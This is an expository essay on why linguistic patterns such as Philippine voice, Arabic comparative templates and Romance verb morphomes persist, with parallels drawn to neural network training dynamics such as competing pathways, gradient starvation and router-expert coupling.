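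Puyuma, Rukai and Tsou use the affixes for thing, place and instrument only to form nouns. Supporters of the older proposal take this to be the original state, while Chen argues that these languages lost the other use. Beguš and colleagues, like Chen, assume that Proto-Austronesian already had both uses. They suggest that the three affixes began even earlier, as prepositions that fused with the verb. Nobody has settled the question. Kaufman's case is weaker on how the system arose than on how it broke down, and his account of the breakdown could be right even if the affixes began as prepositions.

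### Which way the influence runs

Vocabulary and morphology can hold each other in place only if each affects the other. Kaufman's two papers each cover one direction. Kaufman (2017) argues that vocabulary affects morphology: roots that do not separate things from events make the voices symmetrical, and ordinary verb systems appear where that separation develops. Kaufman (2009) argues for the reverse, that a class of verbs emerges because the linker and the shared marking of doers and possessors disappear.

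Together these would make a loop, but both arguments rest largely on the same comparison between Philippine and Indonesian languages. That comparison shows that the traits tend to occur together, but not which changed first. The earliest Malay texts don't show the order either, because they already mark doers and possessors differently.

The roots are also hard to assess separately from the affixes, since linguists judge how noun-like a root is partly by the affixes it takes. Sentences without a voice affix help. In *Hawak ni Jojo ang pera*, 'Jojo holds the money', the root *hawak* stands alone, yet Jojo is still marked as a possessor. In 2009 Kaufman listed such sentences among the problems for his hypothesis, because they show noun-like behaviour without any noun-forming affix. By 2017 he was using them as evidence that the system starts with the roots. He had also said in 2009 that no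 one had yet established whether roots behaved this way in Proto-Austronesian. If they did not, they cannot have preserved the system in its first centuries.

The Tagalog dialect of Batangas suggests that a word's root does not fully determine its grammar. Its speakers can say either *buksan* or *buksi* to tell someone to open a door. *Buksan* can follow *ang*, as a noun would, but *buksi* cannot. Both words have the same root, so the difference must come from the affix.

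The Philippine evidence clearly passes only one of the four tests for lock-in and its cause, which is that a workable alternative must exist. Indonesian languages work perfectly well with ordinary verbs. Kaufman describes no language that began to separate nouns from verbs and then returned to the old system because its affixes were intact, which would be the strongest evidence for mutual support.

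### Borrowing the Arabic comparative

A study of Arabic gives better evidence for one direction of influence, because the source of the new pattern is known. Arabic forms many words by fitting consonants into a template with fixed vowels. For example, *qabīħ* means 'ugly' and *ʔaqbaħ* means 'uglier', where *ʔ* is the catch in *uh-oh*. The comparative keeps the consonants *q-b-ħ* but drops the adjective's vowels. Linguists write its template as ʔaCCaC, where each C stands for one of those consonants.

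Souag (2020), in *When is templatic morphology borrowed?*, notes that such templates are widespread in the Afroasiatic family, which includes Arabic, Aramaic and Berber, and practically absent from the rest of Africa, Asia and Europe. This distribution suggests that they rarely arise, tend to last once they do, and rarely spread to unrelated languages.

As Arabic spread over the past 1,500 years, it surrounded many smaller languages. Souag surveyed the ones where many or most speakers have probably grown up bilingual for at least two centuries, and looked at how they say 'bigger' or 'better'. The table shows the main results.

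| Outcome | Languages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Arabic comparatives | Kumzari, Soqotri, nearly all the Sudanese languages surveyed | Kumzari adds its own suffix, *-tar* |
| A few Arabic comparatives | Jibbali, Hobyot, Ghadames Berber, Northern Domari | Jibbali *axér*, 'better' |
| Arabic comparatives even for native adjectives | Southern Domari, perhaps Nefusi Berber | Domari *tilla*, 'big', but *akbar*, 'bigger' |
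| Speakers apply the template to native adjectives | Siwi, Zuwara and Zraoua Berber, Western Neo-Aramaic, Turoyo, Mehri, Harsusi | Siwi *atrar*, 'new', and *ətrər*, 'newer' |

Southern Domari, an Indic language of Jerusalem, shows that heavy exposure to Arabic is not enough to make speakers apply its comparative template to their own words. Domari speakers seem to use Arabic comparatives for every adjective, even though many of their own adjectives would suit the template. Of the 30 non-Arabic adjectives that Souag found, 20 have exactly three consonants, and 11 of those share a single shape. Speakers could have made *aglad*, 'sweeter', from *gulda*, 'sweet', but no one has recorded such a form.

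Souag's explanation is that the languages in the last row already had templates that worked on adjectives. In Siwi, *azəṭṭaf* is 'black' and *yəzṭəf* is 'he turned black'. The consonants *z-ṭ-f* stay the same while the vowels change, so Siwi speakers had practice separating the two. When they met the Arabic comparative, they only had to learn another template. Domari speakers had no such practice, because their language forms these verbs by adding 'become' to the whole adjective.

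Vocabulary may also have helped children discover the template, since they need to hear adjectives and comparatives that recognizably match. A language can borrow both words from Arabic, as Siwi often has, since about 75% of its adjectives are Arabic. Its own adjective may also resemble the borrowed comparative, as Aramaic *iḥəl*, 'sweet', resembles *aḥla*, 'sweeter'.

Souag thinks the template cannot become productive without enough of these pairs, but the counts support a weaker conclusion. Among the Arabic comparatives in the available texts and examples, 80% matched their adjective in Siwi and 78% in Western Neo-Aramaic, where the template became the main way to form comparatives. The figure was 10% in Domari, but it was also low in Zuwara (9%) and Mehri (13%), where speakers apply the template to native words. Matching pairs may therefore better explain how widely speakers use the template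 than whether they can use it at all. The Domari figure comes from only ten comparatives, and the evidence for native forms in Zuwara is also thin, since the large text collection contains none and the known example, 'blacker', comes from a linguist's separate report.

Soqotri, a relative of Mehri, has templates but has not adopted the Arabic comparative, so having templates does not guarantee that a language will borrow another one. A larger problem is that all seven languages in the last row are Afroasiatic, like Arabic. Their words may resemble Arabic words in ways that made borrowing easier, regardless of their templates. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a relative of Arabic without suitable templates, or an unrelated language with them.

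Beja, an Afroasiatic language of Sudan, comes closest. It forms much of its morphology from roots and patterns, but makes verbs such as 'become big' with a suffix. As Souag's explanation predicts, it has not borrowed the Arabic comparative. Vanhove, in *Roots and patterns in Beja (Cushitic)*, found no clear borrowing from Arabic anywhere in the root-and-pattern system. But Arabic has influenced Beja less than its location might suggest, so weaker contact could also be the reason.

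Similar exposure to the same template had different results depending on how a language's own words were already related to each other. The survey therefore bears on coupling, because it shows existing words and templates influencing new morphology. The reverse influence is plausible, because each native adjective that adopts the template gives children another reason to separate consonants from vowels, but Souag did not test for it. The study also concerns how a pattern enters a language rather than why it stays, which is the question in lock-in.

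### Whether speakers store roots

What Arabic speakers store in memory may determine how much the language's words and templates depend on each other. On one view, they store consonantal roots, such as *q-b-ħ*. Speakers cannot pronounce such a root without a template, and a template means little without roots, so neither could survive alone. On the other view, they store whole words or stems, including the vowels, and make new words by altering them. The vocabulary could then survive the loss of a template much more easily.

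Arabic plurals support the view that speakers start from whole words. The plural of *maktab*, 'office', is *makātib*, and the plural of *maktūb*, 'letter', is *makātīb*. Both singulars have the root *k-t-b*, so the long *ī* in the second plural must reflect the long *ū* of its singular.

The comparative, by contrast, keeps none of the adjective's vowels, and it can restore a consonant that is hidden in the adjective. *Hayyin*, 'easy', and *bayyin*, 'evident', have the same *yy* in the middle, but their comparatives are *ʔahwan*, with a *w*, and *ʔabyan*, with a *y*. Souag concludes that the Classical Arabic comparative starts from the root. *Are there transfer effects in the Arabic comparative?* reaches the same conclusion, contrary to Ratcliffe's earlier claim that all Arabic morphology starts from words.

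These forms show what information speakers need to build a comparative, but not that they store the root separately in memory. A speaker might work out the consonants each time from the adjective and a related verb. Souag's explanation of the borrowing requires only that speakers can extract the consonants, but the stronger claim that roots and templates cannot exist without each other requires stored roots.

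## Why odd verb patterns last in the Romance languages

The Romance languages, which descend from Latin, give better evidence than the Arabic comparative of why a pattern stays in a language, because linguists can use written records and many dialects to trace the same verbs over about two thousand years. Some of these verbs have more than one stem (the part before the ending), and the choice of stem often doesn't depend on meaning.

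### Two patterns in Spanish

The table shows the present tense of *tener*, 'have', and *contar*, 'count'. Indicative forms make plain statements, while subjunctive forms mostly follow expressions such as 'I want' or 'I doubt'. Bold type marks the stems *teng-* and *cuent-*.

| | *tener*, indicative | *tener*, subjunctive | *contar*, indicative | *contar*, subjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | **teng**o | **teng**a | **cuent**o | **cuent**e |
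| you (one person) | tienes | **teng**as | **cuent**as | **cuent**es |
| he, she | tiene | **teng**a | **cuent**a | **cuent**e |
| we | tenemos | **teng**amos | contamos | contemos |
| you (several) | tenéis | **teng**áis | contáis | contéis |
| they | tienen | **teng**an | **cuent**an | **cuent**en |

The Spanish verb *tener*, 'have', uses the stem *teng-* in the 'I' form and throughout the subjunctive, but nowhere else. The same seven forms share a special stem in *crecer*, 'grow' (*crezco*, but *creces*), and in *caer*, 'fall' (*caigo*, but *caes*), which *Velar allomorphy in Ibero-Romance* groups with *tener*. No meaning is common to exactly those seven forms. Linguists call a recurring set like this a morphome. The stem *cuent-*, from *contar*, covers a different set, the singular and 'they' forms. Martin Maiden, in *Some lessons from history*, calls the first set the L-pattern and the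 second the N-pattern. *Tener* partly follows both, since it has *ie* in *tienes*, *tiene* and *tienen*, where *contar* has *ue*.

Both patterns began as side effects of changes in pronunciation. Latin *c*, which sounded like *k*, softened before *e* and *i* but not before *o* and *a*. *Dico* ('I say') and the subjunctive *dicat* therefore kept the hard consonant, while *dicis* ('you say') lost it, which led to Spanish *digo*, *diga* and *dices*. The N-pattern goes back to Latin stress, which usually fell on the root in the singular and 'they' forms. Stressed root vowels then developed differently from unstressed ones. The verbs still show the effects of these sound changes, which ended long ago.

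### Repairs and recruits

As long as verbs keep the same forms, a historian cannot tell whether children learn the pattern or just memorise each verb's forms. Maiden therefore looks at what happens when a verb acquires a new form, and finds two signs that speakers know the pattern.

One sign is coherence, meaning that a change reaches all the forms in the set and no others. In some Corsican dialects, 'I go' got a new vowel and became *bɔgu*. Speakers then carried the vowel through the whole subjunctive, replacing *baga* with *bɔga*, but left 'you go' as *bai*. In Romansh, a language of Switzerland, a similar change ran the other way. The subjunctive of 'do' took a vowel from the subjunctive of 'give', and in many dialects the vowel spread to 'I do'. In the dialect of Parsons it stayed in the subjunctive, so 'I do' no longer matched.

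The other sign is attraction, in which an irregularity from elsewhere takes on an existing pattern. Early Italian had two verbs for 'go', from Latin *vadere* and *ire*. Speakers merged them into one, with *vado*, 'I go', in the N-pattern forms and *gimo*, 'we go', in the rest. Later a third verb, *andare*, replaced the *gimo* forms in Tuscany, giving *andiamo*, but the division stayed the same. Latin also had a suffix, *-sc-*, that marked the start of an event, as in *florescit*, 'it comes into bloom'. After the suffix lost this meaning, Italian speakers kept it only in the N-pattern forms of many verbs, as in *finisco*, 'I finish', but *finiamo*, 'we finish'.

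The Corsican and Romansh repairs support the claim of lock-in because the system returned to its earlier state after a disturbance. Speakers also had a simpler pattern available. All the Romance languages inherited a few common verbs with a special stem only in the subjunctive, such as Old Italian *do*, 'I give', and *dia*, 'that I give'. Speakers could have extended this pattern to other verbs, making the special stem a plain marker of the subjunctive, but outside France and neighbouring areas they almost never did.

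### How one verb helps with another

Maiden suspects that the patterns last because they make verbs predictable. A verb with two stems is harder to learn than a verb with one, but less so if its stems follow the same pattern as those of other verbs. Farrell Ackerman and Robert Malouf measured this kind of help with entropy, a quantity from information theory. The entropy of a form, H(X), is the average number of yes-or-no questions that an ideal guesser would need to identify it, measured in bits. The conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is what remains once the guesser knows another form of the same verb, Y:

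H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x | y)

Here p(x, y) is the share of verbs with *x* in one form and *y* in the other, and p(x | y) is the share of verbs with *y* that also have *x*.

Consider four classes of Spanish verbs, and suppose for simplicity that they are equally common.

| Class | 'You' form | 'I' form | Subjunctive | Sound added to the stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *comer*, 'eat' | comes | como | coma | none |
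| *tener*, 'have' | tienes | tengo | tenga | *g* |
| *crecer*, 'grow' | creces | crezco | crezca | *k* |
| *caer*, 'fall' | caes | caigo | caiga | *ig* |

A learner who knows nothing else about a verb has four equally likely options for the subjunctive, so the subjunctive's entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The 'you' form adds no consonant in any class, so it doesn't help a learner who considers only the added sounds, and the conditional entropy is still 2 bits. The 'I' form removes all the uncertainty, because *tengo* implies *tenga* and *caigo* implies *caiga*, so the conditional entropy is 0.

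Now suppose that half the verbs like *tener* drop the *g* from the subjunctive but keep it in the 'I' form. A quarter of all verbs have a *g* in the 'I' form, and for each of these a learner has to choose between two equally likely subjunctives, which takes 1 bit. The conditional entropy becomes 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 bits. Even the verbs that did not change are harder to predict, since *tengo* no longer guarantees *tenga*. Each verb that follows the template therefore makes it more reliable for the others, much as each typist who knew QWERTY made QWERTY machines more useful.

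Ackerman and Malouf averaged the conditional entropy over every pair of forms in a paradigm. The averages were low across languages, even though the languages differed greatly in how hard a single form was to guess (Round, Esher and Beniamine 2024, *The natural stability of autonomous morphology*).

The history of Italian and French past tenses suggests that two irregularities can also support each other. According to *Morphomes and predictability in the history of Romance perfects*, medieval French verbs varied in both stem and stress, but later lost both kinds of variation. Early Italian speakers instead rearranged the stems to match the stress, and both kinds of variation survive. *Feci*, 'I did', has the stem *fec-* and stress on the root, while *facesti*, 'you did', has the stem *fac-* and stress on the ending. The two-part model of lock-in would predict that the two alternations disappear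 or survive together, as they did here, though two cases are too few to rule out coincidence.

### Why speakers do not level everything

Predictability explains why a pattern does not disappear from only some of its forms, but it does not explain why the pattern exists. If *tener* lost its *g* everywhere, it would inflect like *comer*, and the conditional entropy would again be 0. Speakers often remove special stems. Portuguese *escrever*, 'write', lost the separate stem that its Latin ancestor had used in several past forms, and the stem disappeared from all of those forms together. Analogy also does not always make forms easier to predict from one another. In French, it greatly reduced the number of verb classes but left the average conditional entropy about the same.

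Round and colleagues used simulations to study why these patterns last. They started from an earlier model by Ackerman and Malouf, in which 100 verbs each have eight forms with randomly chosen endings. At each step, the program treats one form of one verb as unknown and fills it in by analogy with verbs that match elsewhere. Each change makes one verb more like another, so all the verbs eventually end up in a single class. More realistic word frequencies only slowed this down. In one version, about 40% of the runs still had two classes after 100,000 steps, but one class already contained half the verbs after 5,000. The researchers argue that an occasional sound change would not prevent this either, because it would only return the system to an earlier point on the same path.

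They then let the program learn from differences as well. A learner who knows *tengo* and *tenga* can guess that a verb with *g* in the 'I' form also has it in the subjunctive, and that a verb without *g* in the 'I' form lacks it in the subjunctive too. The earlier model did not use this second kind of evidence.

A small case shows why the second guess is reasonable. Suppose one form can end in *a*, *b* or *c* and another in *x*, *y* or *z*, and the language uses all six endings but allows only four of the nine pairings. A learner has met one verb, which pairs *a* with *x*. Twenty sets of four pairings fit these conditions. Five of them allow *b* with *x*, while ten allow *b* with *y* and ten allow *b* with *z*. A verb that differs from the first verb in one form is therefore more likely to differ in the other too.

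With both kinds of evidence, the simulated verbs settled into several distinct classes with low but positive entropy. Similar verbs became more alike, and dissimilar ones stayed apart. Round and colleagues present this as a possible explanation, not as proof of what happened in any language, and their model has no separate speakers, generations or meanings. The model also has limited bearing on lock-in, because its runs develop distinct classes from random starting points. A language therefore needs no special history to have classes, and history matters only if the early steps decide which classes survive.

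### Rival explanations

Many alternations may last simply because children copy what they hear. *Digo* is the regular descendant of *dico*, so its survival is no evidence that anyone knows the L-pattern, in which the 'I' form and the subjunctive share a stem. In *The rise and fall of the L-shaped morphome*, Nevins, Rodrigues and Tang (2015) tested whether speakers of Portuguese, Italian and Spanish know it by giving them some forms of invented verbs and asking for another. The speakers did not extend the pattern to these verbs, and the researchers concluded that people learn it only weakly.

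Maiden doubts the participants understood that the forms had to belong to one verb with one meaning, and suggests that speakers may need the pattern only in childhood, while learning their verbs. Both replies remain conjectures without further experiments. *Evaluating the cognitive reality of Spanish irregular morphomic patterns* (2025) has since taken up the question by comparing people with neural networks. The experiment Maiden questions is strong evidence that adults today do not apply the pattern freely to new verbs, but it does not explain why earlier Corsican speakers changed a whole subjunctive to match a single form.

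Frequent use is another explanation. People hear forms like *tengo* so often that they can remember them without help from other verbs. Frequency explains well which verbs stay irregular, but not why the Italian verbs for 'go' divided along the same line as *finisco* and *finiamo*. Frequency can also create a pattern. In some Francoprovençal dialects, spoken around the western Alps, a suffix was spreading through nearly all the forms of one verb class, but it did not reach the present indicative of a few very common verbs, such as 'open'. Speakers then copied this gap into less common verbs where the suffix was already established. In the dialect of Vaux, 'we finish' is *finein*, without the suffix that French has in *finissons*. Analogy is usually expected to simplify, but here it made a nearly regular system more arbitrary.

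Meaning may also help explain the N-pattern, which covers mostly singular and third-person forms of the present. Some linguists regard singular, third person and present as the basic values of a verb. If that made the pattern natural, it should also arise where the old vowel changes never happened, as in central Sardinia, but Maiden finds no new N-pattern alternations there. The dialect of Bonorva is a possible exception. Its verb 'see' has *bio*, 'I see', but *bidimos*, 'we see', and speakers extended the *d* to produce much the same distribution. Maiden attributes this to two separate changes but grants that the records may be too sparse to be sure. If the pattern did not develop in Sardinia without the vowel changes, that is good evidence that early accidents determined it in related languages.

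Borja Herce looked for a similar test in newer alternations. In several Romance languages, some verb forms lost the last consonant of their stem. This happened separately in each language, long after Latin, so the languages cannot have inherited the distribution of these losses from a common ancestor. According to the Institute for the Interdisciplinary Study of Language Evolution's summary, *New paper by Borja Herce assesses the applicability of morphomic templates* (2023), the old templates were very important in shaping the new alternations, as were frequency and grammatical values such as tense. Herce and Cathcart (2024), in *Short vs long stem alternations in Romance verbal inflection*, likewise trace the rise of short stems to existing relations of predictability combined with frequent use.

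Speakers may copy a consonant from other verbs even where the following vowel seems to control it. In Romanian verbs of this kind, *g* is hard before *a*, *o*, *u* and similar vowels, and soft before *e* and *i*. Most of these verbs have the hard consonant in the gerund, the equivalent of English *-ing*. *Fugi*, 'run', was an exception with *fugind*, but scores of dialects changed it to *fugând*, with a hard *g*. If the vowel controlled the consonant, the ending must have changed first, and Maiden can find no reason for it to change in this one verb. More likely, speakers gave *fugi* the same consonant as the other verbs and then changed the vowel to suit it.

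Sound change eventually broke the L-pattern in France. French lost most unstressed final vowels but kept *-a* in a weakened form. The 'I' ending *-o* therefore disappeared, leaving the stem's last consonant at the end of the word, where it often weakened or dropped out. In the subjunctive, *-a* protected the same consonant. Once the two forms differed in many verbs, speakers changed the remaining verbs to match. *Je puis*, 'I can', shares its stem with the subjunctive *puisse*, but the usual form is now *je peux*.

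This is close to the fourth test for lock-in and its cause, in which removing one partner frees the other. Speakers in Italy and Spain also had a few verbs with a special stem only in the subjunctive, but the pattern did not spread to the others. In France such verbs became numerous, and the pattern did spread. The contrast suggests a threshold like the one in the two-part model. However, French and its close relatives share much of their history, so they count as little more than one trial.

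### Rare is not the same as unstable

Joseph Greenberg, who founded the modern study of language universals, proposed in 1978 to treat types of grammar as states and changes between them as processes. In the simplest version, languages without a trait gain it at a fixed entry rate, and languages with it lose it at a fixed exit rate. In the long run gains and losses balance, and the share of languages with the trait is

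entry / (entry + exit)

If languages gain a trait at a rate of 0.01 per century and lose it at a rate of 0.09, the long-run share of languages with the trait is 0.01/0.10, or 10%. Rates of 0.001 and 0.009 also give 10%. But the trait lasts an average of 1 divided by the loss rate, which is about 11 centuries in the first case and 111 in the second. Counting the languages that have the trait cannot distinguish the two cases, because the share depends only on the ratio of the rates.

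Language families can distinguish them. If a common ancestor had the trait and its descendants changed independently, the share that have it after *t* centuries is

s + (1 − s)e^(−(entry + exit)t)

where *s* is the long-run share. After 20 centuries, roughly the age of the Romance family, this gives 22% with the faster rates and 84% with the slower ones. The Philippine voice system, rare in the world but widespread in its own family, looks more like the slow case.

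Cathcart, Herce and Bickel (2022), in *Decoupling Speed of Change and Long-Term Preference in Language Evolution*, separated speed from long-term preference for Romance stem alternations such as *tengo* and *tienes*. They used phylogenetic methods, which place languages on a family tree and estimate the rates of change that best explain their differences. In the two-state model above, speed would be the sum of the two rates, and long-term preference would be the share of each state that those rates eventually produce. They estimated how a verb's frequency and its type of alternation affect both. Long-term preference differed between types of alternation, and frequency helped to preserve irregular verbs. Inertia alone would slow every change without favouring one pattern, so the differences in preference suggest another cause. They do not show whether that cause is predictability, meaning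 or sound.

A low exit rate is not enough for lock-in either. In Greenberg's model, a verb would be just as likely to lose a pattern however many other verbs shared it. If verbs that share a pattern reinforce one another, a verb's exit rate should rise as others lose the pattern, as seems to have happened in France. To test this properly, researchers would have to estimate each verb's exit rate together with the number of verbs that still shared its pattern at the time.

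Alice Harris, a specialist in the languages of the Caucasus, attributes the rarity of some structures to how seldom languages acquire them. Some unusual structures need a long series of ordinary changes, and few languages go through the whole series. If a structure needed four changes in a row and each had a one-in-five chance of following the last, only one language in 625 would complete them. Harris describes one such rare structure in Udi, a language of Azerbaijan, where subject markers can stand inside the root of a verb. On this account, a structure can be rare even if speakers learn it easily and languages keep it for a very long time. The Afroasiatic word templates that Souag describes, which seldom arise but tend to last, fit this explanation.

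In *Evolutionary dynamics of language systems*, Greenhill and colleagues (2017) compared rates of change in grammar and basic vocabulary across 81 Austronesian languages. Most grammatical features changed faster than basic vocabulary, though a smaller group was highly stable. These results give no general reason to expect grammatical patterns to last, so one that survives for two thousand years needs its own explanation.

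## How parts of a network reinforce each other during training

In the Romance languages, each verb that follows a pattern helps learners predict the others. Gradient descent can create a similar dependence inside a neural network, because how fast one weight changes depends on the weights it connects to.

### Features, layers and experts

The simplest case is a feature with one incoming weight, *a*, and a readout with one weight, *b*. For an input of 1, the output is *ab*. If the correct output is 1, the remaining error is e = 1 − ab, and gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

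a′ = b e

b′ = a e

The feature weight and the readout weight each multiply the other's gradient. While the readout weight is 0, the feature weight gets no gradient, however large the error, because changing the feature would not change the output. When both weights are small, they grow slowly at first, then faster as each increases the other's gradient. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derived this pattern, a long plateau in error followed by a rapid drop, for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add.

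In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Braun, Dominé and colleagues solved the two-layer case for a wide range of starting weights. If the weights into and out of the middle layer start equally strong, they stay that way throughout training, so a feature and its readout grow together.

Neighbouring layers depend on each other in the same way, since the weights above and below a layer both multiply its gradient. Mixture-of-experts models add a third pair. In these models, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Only the chosen experts learn from the token, and how well they do determines how the router's scores change.

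### Two pathways for one task

Suppose that two pathways can do the same task equally well. Each is a chain of *D* weights, and the output is the sum of their contributions, u₁ and u₂. The correct output is 1, so the error is e = 1 − u₁ − u₂. Suppose also that each pathway is balanced, meaning that all its weights have the same size, *w*. Its contribution is then u = w^D. The other D − 1 weights multiply the gradient on each weight, so

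w′ = w^(D−1) e

The contribution changes at the rate D w^(D−1) w′, which gives

u′ = D w^(2D−2) e = D u^(2−2/D) e

The error is the same for both pathways, so how an early lead develops depends only on the exponent. At depth 1 the exponent is 0, and both contributions grow at the same rate regardless of their size. At depth 2 it is 1, so each contribution grows in proportion to its size and the ratio between them stays constant. At greater depths, the ratio of the larger contribution to the smaller one increases. The table shows the result when the contributions start at 0.002 and 0.001.

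| Depth | Exponent | Final shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% and 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% and 33% |
| 3 | 4/3 | 97% and 3% |
| 4 | 3/2 | 99% and 1% |

The result for depth 4 is easy to check, because 1/√u₂ − 1/√u₁ stays constant during training. It starts at 31.6 − 22.4, or about 9.3. When the contributions add up to 1, only 0.99 and 0.0095 give the same difference.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) gives the same growth law, but for the separate components of what a single deep linear network computes. In the paper's simulations, deeper networks ended up with a few large components and many very small ones.

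The derivation assumes tiny steps, small and balanced starting weights, equally deep pathways and no nonlinear stages. Balance matters even at depth 2. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies two pathways with one hidden neuron each. In each pathway, the squared readout weight minus the squared size of the input weights stays constant during training, and the larger this difference is, the faster the pathway learns. If the input weights start at 0 and the squared readout weights start at 1 and 0.1, the pathways' final shares are 91% and 9%.

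### Screening off

Once the leading pathway has removed the error, *e* is close to 0 and the other pathway stops growing. The second pathway is no worse at the task, but while the first is working, almost no error is left to train it. If someone deleted the first pathway, the error would return to nearly 1 and the second would grow to replace it.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, demonstrated this with two pathways of four layers each. When they blocked learning in pathway B for the first 150 epochs (passes through the data), pathway A learned every feature and B never caught up. An equally long block starting at epoch 750 had a negligible effect. In another run, they blocked B for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed A's ability to learn one feature. B then learned only that feature. This is strong evidence that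 B could still learn after the block, and failed to catch up only because there was no error left for it to learn from.

In this model, more than one arrangement works, and an early event determines which one results. But the arrangement does not lock in, because every split that adds up to 1 has zero error. If someone moved the shares from 99% and 1% to 70% and 30%, they would stay there because, as in the ordinary Pólya urn, nothing restores a share after a disturbance.

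Adding weight decay, a common setting that keeps shrinking every weight slightly, makes the model lock in at depths above 2. Weight decay keeps a little error in the system, and the larger pathway gains more from that error than the smaller one. A split of 70% and 30% then drifts back until the first pathway's share is nearly 100%, while a split of 30% and 70% drifts towards the second pathway.

Large gradient descent steps instead favor an even split between pathways. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, proved that at depths above 2 the error rises more steeply around a single-pathway solution than around an even split. Gradient descent cannot settle where the error rises too steeply for its step size. For two pathways of depth 4 and a target of 1, their formulas imply that the single-pathway solution is unstable at step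 sizes above 0.5, while the even split stays stable up to about 0.71.

In Kim and Lee's simulations, one pathway first took over, as the small-step theory predicts. The network then began to oscillate around the solution, and the oscillations gradually moved part of the work to the other pathway. The same happened in a small nonlinear network. Practical training often uses step sizes near the limit of stability, so a pathway that dominates early may not stay dominant. Kim and Lee leave attention heads and mixture-of-experts models to future work.

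### Competition and support

The two pathways compete because each one's growth reduces the error that drives the other's growth. In the linguistic explanation, by contrast, vocabulary and morphology reinforce each other. The closest counterpart to this in a network is the relation between a feature and its readout within one pathway.

In the depth-2 model, a damaged part recovers only if its partner is intact, which is the sign of mutual support described earlier. Suppose one pathway contributes 99% of the output, with both weights near 1, and a rival contributes 1%, with both weights at 0.1. If only the first pathway's readout is cut to 0.1, its feature amplifies the readout's gradient, and the pathway recovers to about 97%. If the feature is cut to 0.1 as well, the pathway has no advantage over its rival and ends up contributing half the output.

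Still, a feature that permanently loses its readout stays as it was in this model, because its gradient is 0. The loss of one part leads to the loss of the other only if something else weakens or overwrites the part that remains. Weight decay would do this, and so would other tasks that could use the same neurons.

Two pathways can also support each other if they share a part, because strengthening that part helps both. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analysed linear networks with switches that turn pathways on or off for each task. Their networks had to connect several kinds of input to several kinds of output in every combination, so ten of each would give 100 routes. A network could fit the training data perfectly either by giving each route its own pathway or by sending all of them through one shared layer.

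The network usually learns the shared solution, because every route trains the shared layer while only one route trains each dedicated pathway. It did so reliably once training covered about 40% of the routes, and it could then handle routes it had never seen. Experiments with images of digits and objects gave a similar figure. With large starting weights, however, the networks kept separate representations for each kind of input and failed on untrained routes. The size of the starting weights can therefore determine which solution a network learns. But when the starting weights are small, the structure of the tasks predicts the solution, so this is mostly a case of convergence.

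### When one feature starves another

One feature in the data can keep a network from learning another in the same way. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. In one experiment, the researchers brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats, trained a network to tell them apart, and tested it on unaltered pictures. Brightness alone was enough to classify the training pictures correctly, so training did little to make the network learn what the animals looked like.

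The effect is strong with cross-entropy, the standard measure of error for classifiers and language models. An example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. An example with *p* = 50% contributes 50 times as much as one with *p* = 99%. Once one feature makes the network confident in the correct answer, the network learns almost nothing about other features from examples that contain that one.

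*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified model of very wide networks with two coupled features of unequal strength. It also demonstrates the effect with two curved groups of points. Shifting the points slightly made it possible to separate the groups almost entirely by horizontal position, and a network with 500 hidden neurons then ignored vertical position. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this, but a penalty on large outputs did, because it stopped the network from becoming too confident based on one feature.

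This resembles lock-in because the neglected solution was workable but ordinary training did not lead to it. However, the network favored the dominant feature because it was stronger or more frequent in the data. A different seed would probably have given the same result, so this case fails the early-selection test.

### Layers that learned together

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested how closely neighbouring layers fit each other. They trained eight-layer networks, each on 500 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then kept a trained network's first few layers fixed, gave the layers above them new random weights, and trained those layers on the same 500 classes. Upper layers that worked well with the fixed ones existed, because the original network had them.

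The new networks matched the original accuracy of 62.5% when one or two layers were kept. They did worse with three to five, most clearly with four or five, and were nearly back to the original level with six or seven. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the middle layers had become co-adapted, meaning that they worked together in a way the upper layers could not relearn alone. The loss of accuracy disappeared when all the layers could change.

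This result, from a real image task rather than a linear model, is good evidence that layers come to fit each other. It is weaker evidence that they hold each other in place. The recovery shows that the lower layers did not prevent a good solution once they were free to change. But accuracy doesn't show whether they moved to a new arrangement or stayed put while the upper layers adapted to them. The fourth test for lock-in and its cause would require measuring how far the lower layers moved after losing the layers they had trained with, compared with layers that kept theirs.

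### Routers and experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the output of a layer for a token with activations *x* is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

where the sum covers only the selected experts, E(x) is an expert's output, and *g* is the weight the router gives it. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, showed that a token changes the router's weights for a selected expert and that expert's own incoming weights along the same direction, *x*. Over time, both therefore accumulate a record of the same tokens. An expert that the router does not select learns nothing from the token.

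Ahrac and colleagues found the expected match in OLMoE, DeepSeek and Qwen models, where experts responded more strongly to tokens that the router scored more highly for them. In OLMoE, the match was already present at the first checkpoint they measured, after 5,000 training steps. They also removed the router's direction from the experts' input while keeping the choice of experts fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, the loss rose 1.6 to 54 times as much as it typically did when they removed other directions that the same experts use. The router and experts therefore rely on some of the same information. However, in a model they trained themselves, the match rose early and then partly declined.

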